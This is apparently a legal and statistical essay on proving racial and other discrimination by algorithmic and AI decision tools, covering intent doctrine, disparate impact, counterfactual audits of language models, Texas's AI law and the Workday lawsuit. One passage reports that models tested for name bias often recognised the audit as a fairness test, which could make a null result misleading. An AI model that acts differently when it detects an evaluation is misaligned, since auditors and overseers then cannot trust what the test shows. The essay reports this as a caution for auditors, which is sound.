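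Powell's concern that Georgia had no practical way to rebut the statistics is even weaker here, because an agency can rerun its software and disclose the weights. Brenner and colleagues use this point to support their proposal. An agency that can't disclose the weights because of its contract with the vendor chose to accept that restriction.

The biggest change is that an expert may be able to test for discrimination against one person, not only against a group. Baldus could not say whether race had affected McCleskey's own sentence. If the agency has saved a claimant's file, an expert can change the race in it and see whether that person's score changes.

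Powell's demand for proof of purpose still applies, because rerunning a tool can show why a score came out as it did but not why officials chose the tool. His worry about the consequences of a ruling also still applies in part, since one successful claim might cast doubt on every score the tool had produced. The remedy would be easier than in McCleskey's case, though, because an agency can correct a tool and rescore people.

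Rerunning a decision also requires the same version of the tool. If an agency retrains its model every month, a test in December is weak evidence about a decision in June unless someone kept the June version. The provider of an online language model may change or withdraw it without the agency's consent.

Part of Powell's objection returns with language models, because they usually choose their words partly at random and can give different recommendations for the same file. Suppose a model recommends detention in 60% of runs when a defendant has a typically Black name and in 50% when he has a typically white one. An expert would need about 390 runs with each name to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% level. By Brennan's method, the name made the difference in only 10 of every 60 recommendations to detain a defendant with a typically Black name, or about 17%. Even with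 strong proof that the model responds to race, the claimant would have only weak proof that race decided his own case.

### Protected traits as inputs

A tool that takes race or sex as an input classifies people by that trait, so the claimant need not find a hidden motive. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, shows that the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let governments and employers defend such classifications with accurate statistics about groups.

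In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men with figures that put young men's drunk-driving rate at more than ten times young women's. The Court struck the law down because most young men did not drive drunk. Two years later it ruled that an employer could not charge women more for pensions because women live longer on average, although it called that generalisation "unquestionably true". In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), an expert had told a Texas jury that being Black made a defendant statistically more likely to commit future violence. The Court wrote that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to make that argument.

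An accurate prediction is no defence to using race, and a claimant doesn't need to show a disparity. The list of inputs may be enough to prove intent, but it can be hard to get. A settlement between the National Football League and its former players compared each player's cognitive test results with the normal range for his race, so Black players needed more serious impairments to qualify for payment. Nobody challenged this in court for three years, partly because the league had not documented the practice publicly.

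Starr notes that criminal risk tools do not typically use race but often use measures of poverty. She argues that using these measures is also unlawful under *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), in which the Court refused to let a state treat a probationer as dangerous by "lumping him together with other poor persons".

Courts review sex classifications less strictly than racial ones, especially where physical differences are involved. Some people defend using sex as an input because women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a sex-specific score in *State v. Loomis* (2016), although the defendant argued due process, not equal protection. Starr replies that the U.S. Supreme Court has rejected the idea that fairness requires separate standards to make predictions equally accurate for men and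 women.

### The counterfactual test

A tool may respond to signs of a protected trait even when the trait is not an official input. Investigators can look for this with a counterfactual test.

1. The investigator obtains the version of the tool that the agency used, its settings and the exact file it processed.
2. She chooses a signal of the trait, such as a stated race, a name or a dialect, and decides what must stay the same.
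3. She makes a copy of the file that differs only in that signal.
4. She runs both files, many times if the output varies. She also runs pairs that differ in something meaningless, such as a comma, to measure how often the output changes anyway.
5. She compares the results and records which version of the file the tool treated worse.

To test the tool in general rather than a single decision, she repeats this on many files and corrects for the number of comparisons.

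A positive result shows that the signal changed that version's output on those files. This is better evidence of cause than any regression in the sentencing studies, because nothing else differed. It does not show that anyone wanted the result. But once officials know that their tool treats otherwise identical people differently by race, a claimant can argue that they are knowingly applying a racial rule of the kind Starr describes. The officials would reply that they chose the tool for other reasons, and courts would have to decide which account fits better.

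A null result proves much less. A tool might give 2 points for each earlier arrest and 3 points for living in a certain, mostly Black postcode, and flag anyone with 7 points. A man from that postcode with two arrests scores exactly 7. Changing his name or stated race does nothing, because neither is an input, but changing his postcode lowers his score to 4. Testing only name and race gives the same null result whether the designer added the postcode to flag Black defendants, which is illegal, or because it predicted new arrests, which is probably legal.

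Real case files contain many such proxies. A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police narratives with race, names and skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) built software for this, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, they describe the software and measure how well the remaining text predicts race. A language model rated the clues to race in 1,445 police reports, and they used the ratings to rank arrestees within each county. Each figure below is the chance that such a ranking puts a non-white arrestee above a white one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

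| Information the reader has | Chance of a correct ranking |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.82 |
| Race, names and skin colour removed, as the law requires | 0.70 |
| Locations, hair and eye colour removed as well | 0.63 |
| Only basic facts, such as the county and alleged offence | 0.53 |

An investigator who swaps only the name and the stated race leaves most of the clues behind the 0.70 in place. If a tool penalises people for those clues, it will penalise both copies of the file equally, and the test will find no difference. Although the figures come from a language model's guesses rather than a prosecutor's, and a tool may ignore a clue that is there, they show that many clues remain after a name swap.

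The investigator could change more of the file, including the neighbourhood and the way the person speaks. Walia and colleagues cite a view of race as a "bundle of sticks", in which neighbourhood and speech are part of what race means socially. But the more she changes, the more easily the agency can say that she altered something it may lawfully consider. Researchers who compare criminal sentences have the same dispute about which variables to control for.

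### Dialect and name experiments on language models

The best-known experiment on indirect signals, published by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in 2024, adapted the matched-guise method, in which sociolinguists play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners to describe the speakers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) explains that the language models received tweets with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, then described the writers. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models convicted speakers of African American English and sentenced them to death more often. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the models were comparatively positive about African Americans when race was explicit, and that the gap between these judgments and those based on dialect was widest in the newer models of the time,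 such as GPT-4.

Later models show the same split. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models released up to 2025, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts. When only the name changed, the models called people with Black names hireable slightly more often than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. When the same content appeared in African American English, they called the writer hireable 31 points less often. In each experiment, all 19 models leaned in the same direction.

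Some of the dialect penalty may be a reaction to informal writing rather than race, and Törnberg used only 15 pairs of self-introductions for this question. An employer might lawfully prefer a formal self-introduction, but that defence is much weaker when a parole board's software summarises a prisoner's letter. Either way, a vendor could run a name test on hiring, find no penalty for Black applicants, and miss a dialect gap ten times as large.

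Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can easily see. If so, intent would, oddly, be easier to prove for the correction than for the larger dialect penalty. A developer who deliberately trained a model to rate minority names higher would have acted with race in mind, while probably nobody intended the dialect penalty.

Only some of the recent tests concern decisions that officials make. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue et al., 2025) had 16 models sentence defendants in cases drawn from 1,100 Chinese judgments. It changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age, to create 177,100 versions, then used a regression to compare the sentence lengths for versions of the same case. Each model was tested on 96 such changes, so chance alone would produce about five significant results at the 5% level. Of the 15 models tested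 at the least random setting, 14 had significantly more than that. Where the defendant's sex mattered, the models were generally more lenient to women, and where household registration mattered, they were harsher to rural defendants. Real Chinese courts show both patterns.

Fewer biases were statistically significant when the models' output was more random, but noise can hide a bias that remains. An auditor should therefore test a model both at the setting the agency uses and at the least random one. The experiment covered mostly small and mid-sized models. Their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so courts should not rely on these models even if they are unbiased.

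Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, found little effect from swapping names or other signs of identity in invented criminal cases. Across 11 models, the recommendation changed in 3.7% of about 110 pairs, below the 5% they measured for trivial changes such as punctuation. They then built 200 pairs from real defendants' charges, ages and records, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 7.5% of them. If the true rate were 5%, a result at least that high would occur about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a racial effect. A flip rate also counts changes in both directions. If half of a model's flips were harsher to Black defendants and half were harsher to white defendants, the model would be erratic, but the flips would not show bias against either group.

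*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) also shows why the direction of an effect matters. It tested 11 models on emergency calls in which the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or gave no race. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect, and the other two showed effects in opposite directions. In the most racially charged scenario, 7 of the 11 models responded less urgently in English when the suspect was described as Black. A less urgent response may spare the suspect a dangerous encounter with the police, but it may also delay help for the caller.

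*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) covers the newest models in these tests. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white and other applicants was significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers also planted artificial disparities in the data to check their method. The method recovered a gap of 0.5 places in a ranking almost exactly, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.1 places or less.

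Their null result is therefore good evidence against a large name effect in those models, but it doesn't cover dialect. The models could also often identify the tests. When the researchers showed them candidates who were identical except for their names and then asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked all such candidates equally, but did the same when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical applications and not caution about race. When the researchers disguised the tests by varying the applicants' qualifications, the models volunteered that description only 2% of the time. A court should ask whether an audit was disguised in this way before giving much weight to a finding of no discrimination.

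The apparent bias can also depend on which signal of group membership a test uses. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group produced only partly overlapping changes. The apparent bias could even reverse direction. Asking a model about bias cannot replace testing its decisions. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of immigration decisions with older models, the models' answers stated that gender should not influence the outcome, but their decisions slightly favored women.

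### Texas's intent rule

Texas has written the intent standard into a law about AI. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the chapter, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent.

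A broader earlier bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination to include an unlawful "impact" on a group. In March 2025, its sponsor replaced it with a version that requires intent. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Texas Two Step State Lawmakers Grapple with AI Regulation*, described the new version as consistent with a recent Justice Department directive.

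Only the state attorney general can sue under the chapter, and he must first give the company or agency 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. Courts presume that the defendant used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise.

Ackie, Flores and colleagues (*Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, 2025) are right that the law eliminates disparate impact as a theory of discrimination under the Act. But the statute's words "by itself" leave disparate impact available as evidence. The attorney general could combine unequal results with a counterfactual test and an email in which a manager discusses those results, much as *Arlington Heights* allows. The rule applies only to this section of Texas law, so it does not abolish disparate impact claims under other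 statutes.

Supporters can say that the rule matches the constitutional standard and gives developers a clear line. A company that builds a tool for a lawful purpose is not liable merely because the groups the tool scores differ. The law also protects a defendant that finds a violation through its own testing, so developers have less reason to avoid testing.

Critics can reply that the rule adds little because Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination, as Fisher Phillips notes in *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas*. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill records testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, which an intent rule can't reach. Among the designers and buyers discussed above, the Texas rule, like *Feeney*, does not cover an agency that knows about a disparity and accepts it.

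The law may be more useful for the investigative power it gives the attorney general. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the training data, the measures the company uses to judge performance, and the tool's known limitations. Claimants usually lack this information and cannot use the power themselves. This is especially awkward when courts, prisons or benefits agencies use the tool, because the Texas attorney general normally represents the state. A prisoner who thinks a state agency's software discriminates would have to persuade the attorney general to investigate a client.

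## Disparate impact as a standard of proof

Unlike Texas's AI statute, federal employment law has long allowed employers to be held liable for a neutral practice that nobody meant to be discriminatory. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a claimant can begin with group statistics, and the employer must then justify the practice that produced them.

### The three steps

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it began requiring a written test for other jobs. It also required a high school diploma, which 34% of the state's white men and 12% of its Black men had. White employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs satisfactorily. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. The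 Supreme Court held that this finding did not protect the company, because Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". Duke Power could keep its requirements only if they were related to job performance, which they were not.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court considered whether a paper mill had justified its employment tests. Shortly before trial, the mill had hired a psychologist to check whether the tests predicted performance, and he compared employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Court rejected the study partly because nobody knew what standards the supervisors had used, and partly because the employees were mostly experienced white workers in senior jobs, while the tests screened inexperienced applicants, many of them not white. A software vendor makes the same mistake if it validates a hiring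 tool on a company's senior staff and then sells it for screening school-leavers. The Court added that a claimant could still challenge a job-related test by showing that another would serve the employer "without a similarly undesirable racial effect".

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended the disparate impact doctrine to decisions based on personal judgment. A Black teller had lost four promotions to white colleagues at a bank with no formal promotion criteria. The Court reasoned that if the doctrine covered only tests and fixed rules, an employer could escape liability by adding an interview to its test. The same reasoning applies to a hiring score that a manager may overrule. Four justices added that the claimant must identify the specific practice behind a disparity.

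A majority adopted that requirement in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown only that nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers held most of the better ones. The Court also ruled that claimants must persuade the judge at every stage, including on whether the practice was justified. Congress reversed that last rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks much of the doctrine, gives the resulting steps as follows.

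1. The claimant demonstrates that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by demonstrating that an alternative would serve as well with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

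The Act defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so an employer loses step 2 if the evidence is evenly balanced. A claimant who wins at step 2 does not have to show that an alternative practice exists. The Act also relaxes step 1. If a claimant can show that the parts of a hiring process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter for software that combines hundreds of facts into a single recommendation.

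### Robust causality

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A nonprofit had accused a Texas agency of keeping Dallas segregated by steering tax credits for low-income housing towards Black neighbourhoods. The Court warned that a statistical disparity alone is not enough. The claimant must meet a "robust causality" requirement by pointing to a policy that causes the disparity, so that defendants are not liable for "racial disparities they did not create". When the case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed it because the nonprofit had not identified such a policy.

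On a broad reading of the phrase, an employer could avoid liability whenever a disparity began elsewhere. *Griggs* would then have come out the other way, because Duke Power did not create the gap between Black and white men's schooling. The narrower reading fits both cases. Under it, the claimant must show that the defendant's practice turned an existing difference into lost jobs or homes, and that the loss did not come from some other practice or from who chose to apply.

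Software can make it easier to show which practice caused a disparity. If a landlord's tool rejects applicants with short credit histories, which are more common in one group, an expert can take the same applicants, remove the tool, and count how many more from each group would have passed the landlord's remaining checks. The workers in Wards Cove had no comparable way to separate the effects of one hiring practice from those of another.

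### Two numerical tests

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In the running example, 60% of group A and 80% of group B avoid a flag. The ratio of these favourable rates is 0.75, which fails the rule because it is below 0.8.

The other test is whether the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. It measures the gap in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a chance gap. For two groups of *n* people each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) × 2/n), where *p* is the favourable rate for everyone together. Here *p* is 0.7, so with 5,000 people in each group the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and the 20-point gap is about 22 standard errors.

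| People in each group | Favourable rates | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60% and 80% | 0.75 | 22 |
| 100 | 60% and 80% | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 60% and 80% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.7% and 80.0% | 0.996 | 5.3 |

Courts usually look for a gap of about two standard errors, which chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time. The example with 25 people in each group fails the four-fifths rule but falls short of two standard errors. If its 15 flags were assigned at random, group A would get ten or more of them about 11% of the time. The last row shows a gap that is almost certainly real but too small to matter much. Under the Guidelines, a difference that passes the four-fifths rule can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and one that fails the rule may not count if the numbers are small.

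The two-standard-error test entered employment law through *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about intentional discrimination. Courts have since borrowed it for disparate impact. Of the 405 teachers whom a suburban district near St. Louis hired over two years, 15 were Black, or 3.7%. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers including the city of St. Louis, and 5.7% excluding it. The shortfall was more than six standard errors against the first figure and less than two against the second. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision on which labour market was the right one. As in *Mosby*, the result depended mainly on the choice of comparison group.

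In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a statistically significant gap is enough at step 1, even if the gap is not practically significant. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs. More than 99% of white officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed, so the ratio of pass rates was about 0.99. But Black officers failed about four times as often, and over eight years the difference was far too large to attribute to chance. The court reasoned that practical significance had no workable definition and that the later steps would protect an employer with a good reason for its test.

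*Jones* also shows that the four-fifths rule can miss large disparities when a tool flags few people. If it flags fewer than 20% of the people in every group, each group's favourable rate is above 80%, so the ratio of those rates cannot fall below 0.8. A benefits agency that investigates 10% of one group's claims and 1% of another's would pass with a ratio of 0.91. By contrast, the rule is too sensitive when few people succeed. If an employer hires 1.5% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 0.75, although the gap is half a percentage point. With 5,000 applicants in each group, that gap would be about 1.9 standard errors.

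Practical significance also matters at step 2. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 between a score and job performance is two standard errors from zero, but the score accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. A vendor could truthfully call it a statistically significant predictor even though it would be nearly useless for choosing staff.

### Many tests and incomplete models

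If an auditor tests a fair tool on 20 subgroups, such as women over 40 or Latino men in one county, each at the 5% level, she has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. This assumes the tests are independent, so that the chance of all 20 correctly showing nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Overlap between subgroups usually lowers the chance of a false alarm. A simple correction is to require each test to show a result that chance would produce only 0.25% of the time, which means a gap of about three standard errors. Choosing the comparison in advance, or repeating it on new data, also works.

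Splitting the data can also hide a real gap. In the example with 100 people in each group, the gap is 3.1 standard errors. If those people are divided evenly among four offices with the same rates, each office has 25 people in each group and a gap of 1.5 standard errors. No office's gap is significant alone, although the total evidence is the same. An analyst should combine the offices' results, as a researcher could do with California's counties, before concluding that there is no gap to explain.

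Defendants also object that a regression omits relevant variables. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the employment decision that McCleskey's dissenters relied on. North Carolina's agricultural extension service had once employed Black and white staff in separate branches. After the branches merged, a regression controlling for education, length of service and job title found that Black employees earned $331 less than white employees in 1974. The lower courts dismissed the regression because it left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court held that omitting a variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it, though a regression that leaves out the major factors can still be worthless.

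Under *Bazemore*, a defendant must do more than list variables the claimant's expert left out. An employer with the full data can often test whether an omission matters by adding the variable and seeing whether the gap disappears.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The Boston drug test led to an early dispute at step 3. The officers argued that hair products and contamination could cause false positives. In 2016 the appeals court accepted that the hair test was job related, but held that a fact-finder could still favour an alternative, in which the department followed a positive hair test with a series of random urine tests. That might have cleared innocent officers and reduced the racial gap without letting drug users through.

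Searching for alternatives takes less work with software. Developers can usually train many versions of a model that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose a landlord uses a tool that flags applicants likely to miss rent, and an expert retrains it without one input that adds little accuracy. She tests both versions on the records of 10,000 past tenants.

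| | Original tool | Retrained tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in group A | 2,000 of 5,000 | 1,800 of 5,000 |
| Flagged in group B | 1,000 of 5,000 | 1,200 of 5,000 |
| Ratio of favourable rates | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Flagged tenants who had missed rent | 1,500 of 3,000 | 1,485 of 3,000 |

With the alternative tool, the gap falls from 20 points to 12, but the tool finds 15 fewer bad payers. The landlord can argue that this makes the alternative worse, and the expert can answer that the original tool's own total would probably vary by more than 15 from one set of tenants to the next. Whether her answer succeeds depends on how strictly the court reads "equally effective". If courts required identical performance, nearly every alternative would fail, because two models almost never perform identically. If courts tolerated large losses in performance, landlords would lose more rent in exchange for the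 smaller gap.

The 1991 Act prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race, sex, religion or national origin. An alternative therefore has to use one formula for everyone, without a lower cut-off for the group that does worse.

### Which decisions the doctrine reaches

| Decision | Basis for a federal effects claim | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
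| Hiring, promotion, dismissal | Title VII and the age and disability statutes | Workers and the government |
| Renting or selling a home | Fair Housing Act | Private claimants and the government |
| Lending | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, now in dispute | Borrowers and regulators |
| Programmes with federal money | Agency rules under Title VI, where any remain | The agency that provides the money |
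| Sentencing | No statute; equal protection requires intent | |

Disparate impact doctrine is strongest where private companies make the decisions and weakest where the state holds the most power over a person. Title VII covers a prison's use of software to hire guards, but not its use of software to score prisoners. The Fair Housing Act applies to a city that screens tenants for public housing, but no comparable statute applies to a judge who reads a bail score.

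Title VI once filled part of that gap, because many courts, police forces and prisons receive federal grants. Agencies had written rules that prohibited grant recipients from using methods with discriminatory effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those rules. Since then, a defendant who objects to a pretrial tool's effects has had to persuade the funding agency to act.

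### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order governs federal agencies. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* points out that it does not affect private lawsuits.

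On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department repealed the parts of its Title VI rules that prohibited discriminatory effects. It argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and gives agencies no power to go further. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court had assumed without deciding that such rules were valid. For decision aids in criminal justice, the repeal matters more than any other step in the retreat from disparate impact, because the Justice Department funds many of the agencies that use them. The Education Department dropped its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

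In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued two opinions. One, on Title VII, responds to a question from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the statute. The Office argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, because nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates had done better. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate.

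To avoid that pressure, the Office interprets disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. It would presume that practices such as aptitude tests and criminal background checks are job related, and it would accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. It would also require claimants to offer strict proof of causation and an equally effective alternative. Under this interpretation, a résumé tool with even a weak connection to job performance would probably survive a legal challenge.

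*Ricci* gives the Office less support than the Office suggests. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because a statistical gap alone did not justify throwing out the test results. It also said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The law therefore already restrains employers who change outcomes in response to a statistical gap, and it leaves room for a developer to compare models before release.

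However, an employer that checks 20 subgroups will often find a statistically significant gap even in a fair tool, and may feel pressure to settle a claim or adjust its hiring to avoid the cost of a legal defense. Better statistical thresholds would address much of this problem without making claimants prove intent.

The text of the 1991 Act is a larger problem for the Office. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour. The Office calls an equally effective alternative a prerequisite for liability, but under the statute, as the Office's own summary acknowledges, the claimant needs one only if the employer has justified its practice. The Office also cites *Wards Cove* on the cost of alternatives, but Congress told courts to apply the law on that point as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards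 Cove* was decided. The Office can instead rely on *Watson*, where four justices, not a majority, had said much the same a year earlier.

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University and Columbia, make related criticisms, arguing that the Office mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine as a check on AI. She writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An intent test would seldom address that question, since an employer can buy a useless tool in good faith.

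The second opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), concludes that the credit statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. Under *Inclusive Communities*, a statute covers effects if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the mindset of actors. The employment and housing statutes have phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", while the credit statute only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against" applicants because of a protected trait. This textual argument is stronger than the one about Title VII. However, the Federal Reserve had read the credit statute to cover effects since 1977, relying on its legislative history, and some lower courts agreed. The Office itself advised in 2018 that such a reading was reasonable. In the 2026 opinion, it also accepts that a lender discriminates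 intentionally if it picks a neutral factor because it expects the factor to track race.

### Whether Callais changes the law

The Office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Congress had amended section 2 to prohibit certain discriminatory results. The Office argues that Title VII needs the same update. Balls and Strikes, a site critical of the Court, also expects the reasoning to spread beyond voting.

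*Callais* does not decide any question about employment or software, but it shows that a majority of the justices will read a statute about results as a way of finding intent. The Office also borrows the *Callais* requirement of an alternative that meets all of the defendant's legitimate goals just as well. There are good reasons to treat Title VII differently. Section 2 used vague terms, whereas the 1991 Act states who must demonstrate what. The usual remedy also differs, because a redistricting case can lead a state to draw boundaries by race, while an employer can replace a bad test with a better one. It is uncertain whether the Court would accept these distinctions. It referred to "our color-blind Constitution" in *Allen v. Milligan* in June 2026, a week before the Title VII opinion, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes that this was the first time the Court had declared the Constitution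 color-blind.

For now, plaintiffs can still use the doctrine in court. The Office's opinion is not law, and judges owe it no deference, as Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains. Former officials warn that employers who abandon validation because of the opinion could still lose private or state lawsuits, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The practical loss is in enforcement, where CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* predicts that employees who complain to the EEOC will find it harder to succeed.

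The EEOC has also been removing the rules that make numbers and validation central to these cases. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin (2026), *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has proposed to end the workforce demographics reports that employers file (EEOC (2026)). It also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but courts could still use the calculation, since the statute never contained it.

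### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on disparate impact in AI is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers that used Workday's platform repeatedly rejected him. He alleges that its recommendation tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. Workday was not itself the prospective employer, so he argues that it acted as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on that basis in July 2024, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) recounts.

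Lin's May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* describes one tool, Candidate Skills Match, that extracts skills from a job posting and an application and shows the employer how well they match, from "strong" to "low". Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. She reasoned that the main question, whether the system had a disparate impact on them, was "susceptible to common proof", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

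The age claim follows older and narrower rules than the three steps. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims for age but noted that the 1991 Act had not changed that part of the age statute, so *Wards Cove* still applies. The employer can defend a practice as a reasonable factor other than age without showing necessity, and the claimant cannot win just by finding a less discriminatory alternative. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring such claims at all. Lin ruled that they can, and in July 2026 she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Office's Title VII opinion does not affect this claim, because the Office expressly declined to address age.

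In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). Workday replied that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. That would answer a claim of intentional discrimination but not one about effects. The disability statute also prohibits criteria that tend to screen out "an individual with a disability", so the disability claim depends less on group statistics than the others.

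The main dispute is now about proof. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject proposed nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case combines three features, which two companies built with different data and each customer configures for itself. This is a step 1 objection, and the vague phrase "AI recommendation system" makes it easier to raise. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the May 2025 order mostly uses that phrase without defining it. The claimants could meet the objection by testing each feature separately.

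Workday also says that there is no evidence its features scored most of the 15,000 people, that the data it handed over contain no ages, and that the claimants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the claimants do not yet have a disparity to which either numerical test could be applied. An expert could estimate ages from graduation years, although many older applicants leave those off.

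Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. It notes that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit are mostly people who did not get the jobs, so their reports would look alike whether or not the software discriminated. It would be more useful to compare the rates at which employers interview younger and older applicants. Suppose that employers without the features interview 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, while employers with them interview 10% and 5%. The gap between age groups is three points wider at employers with the features, which would be evidence against the features if the two sets of employers were otherwise similar. Records from the same employers before and after they switched a feature on would be better evidence.

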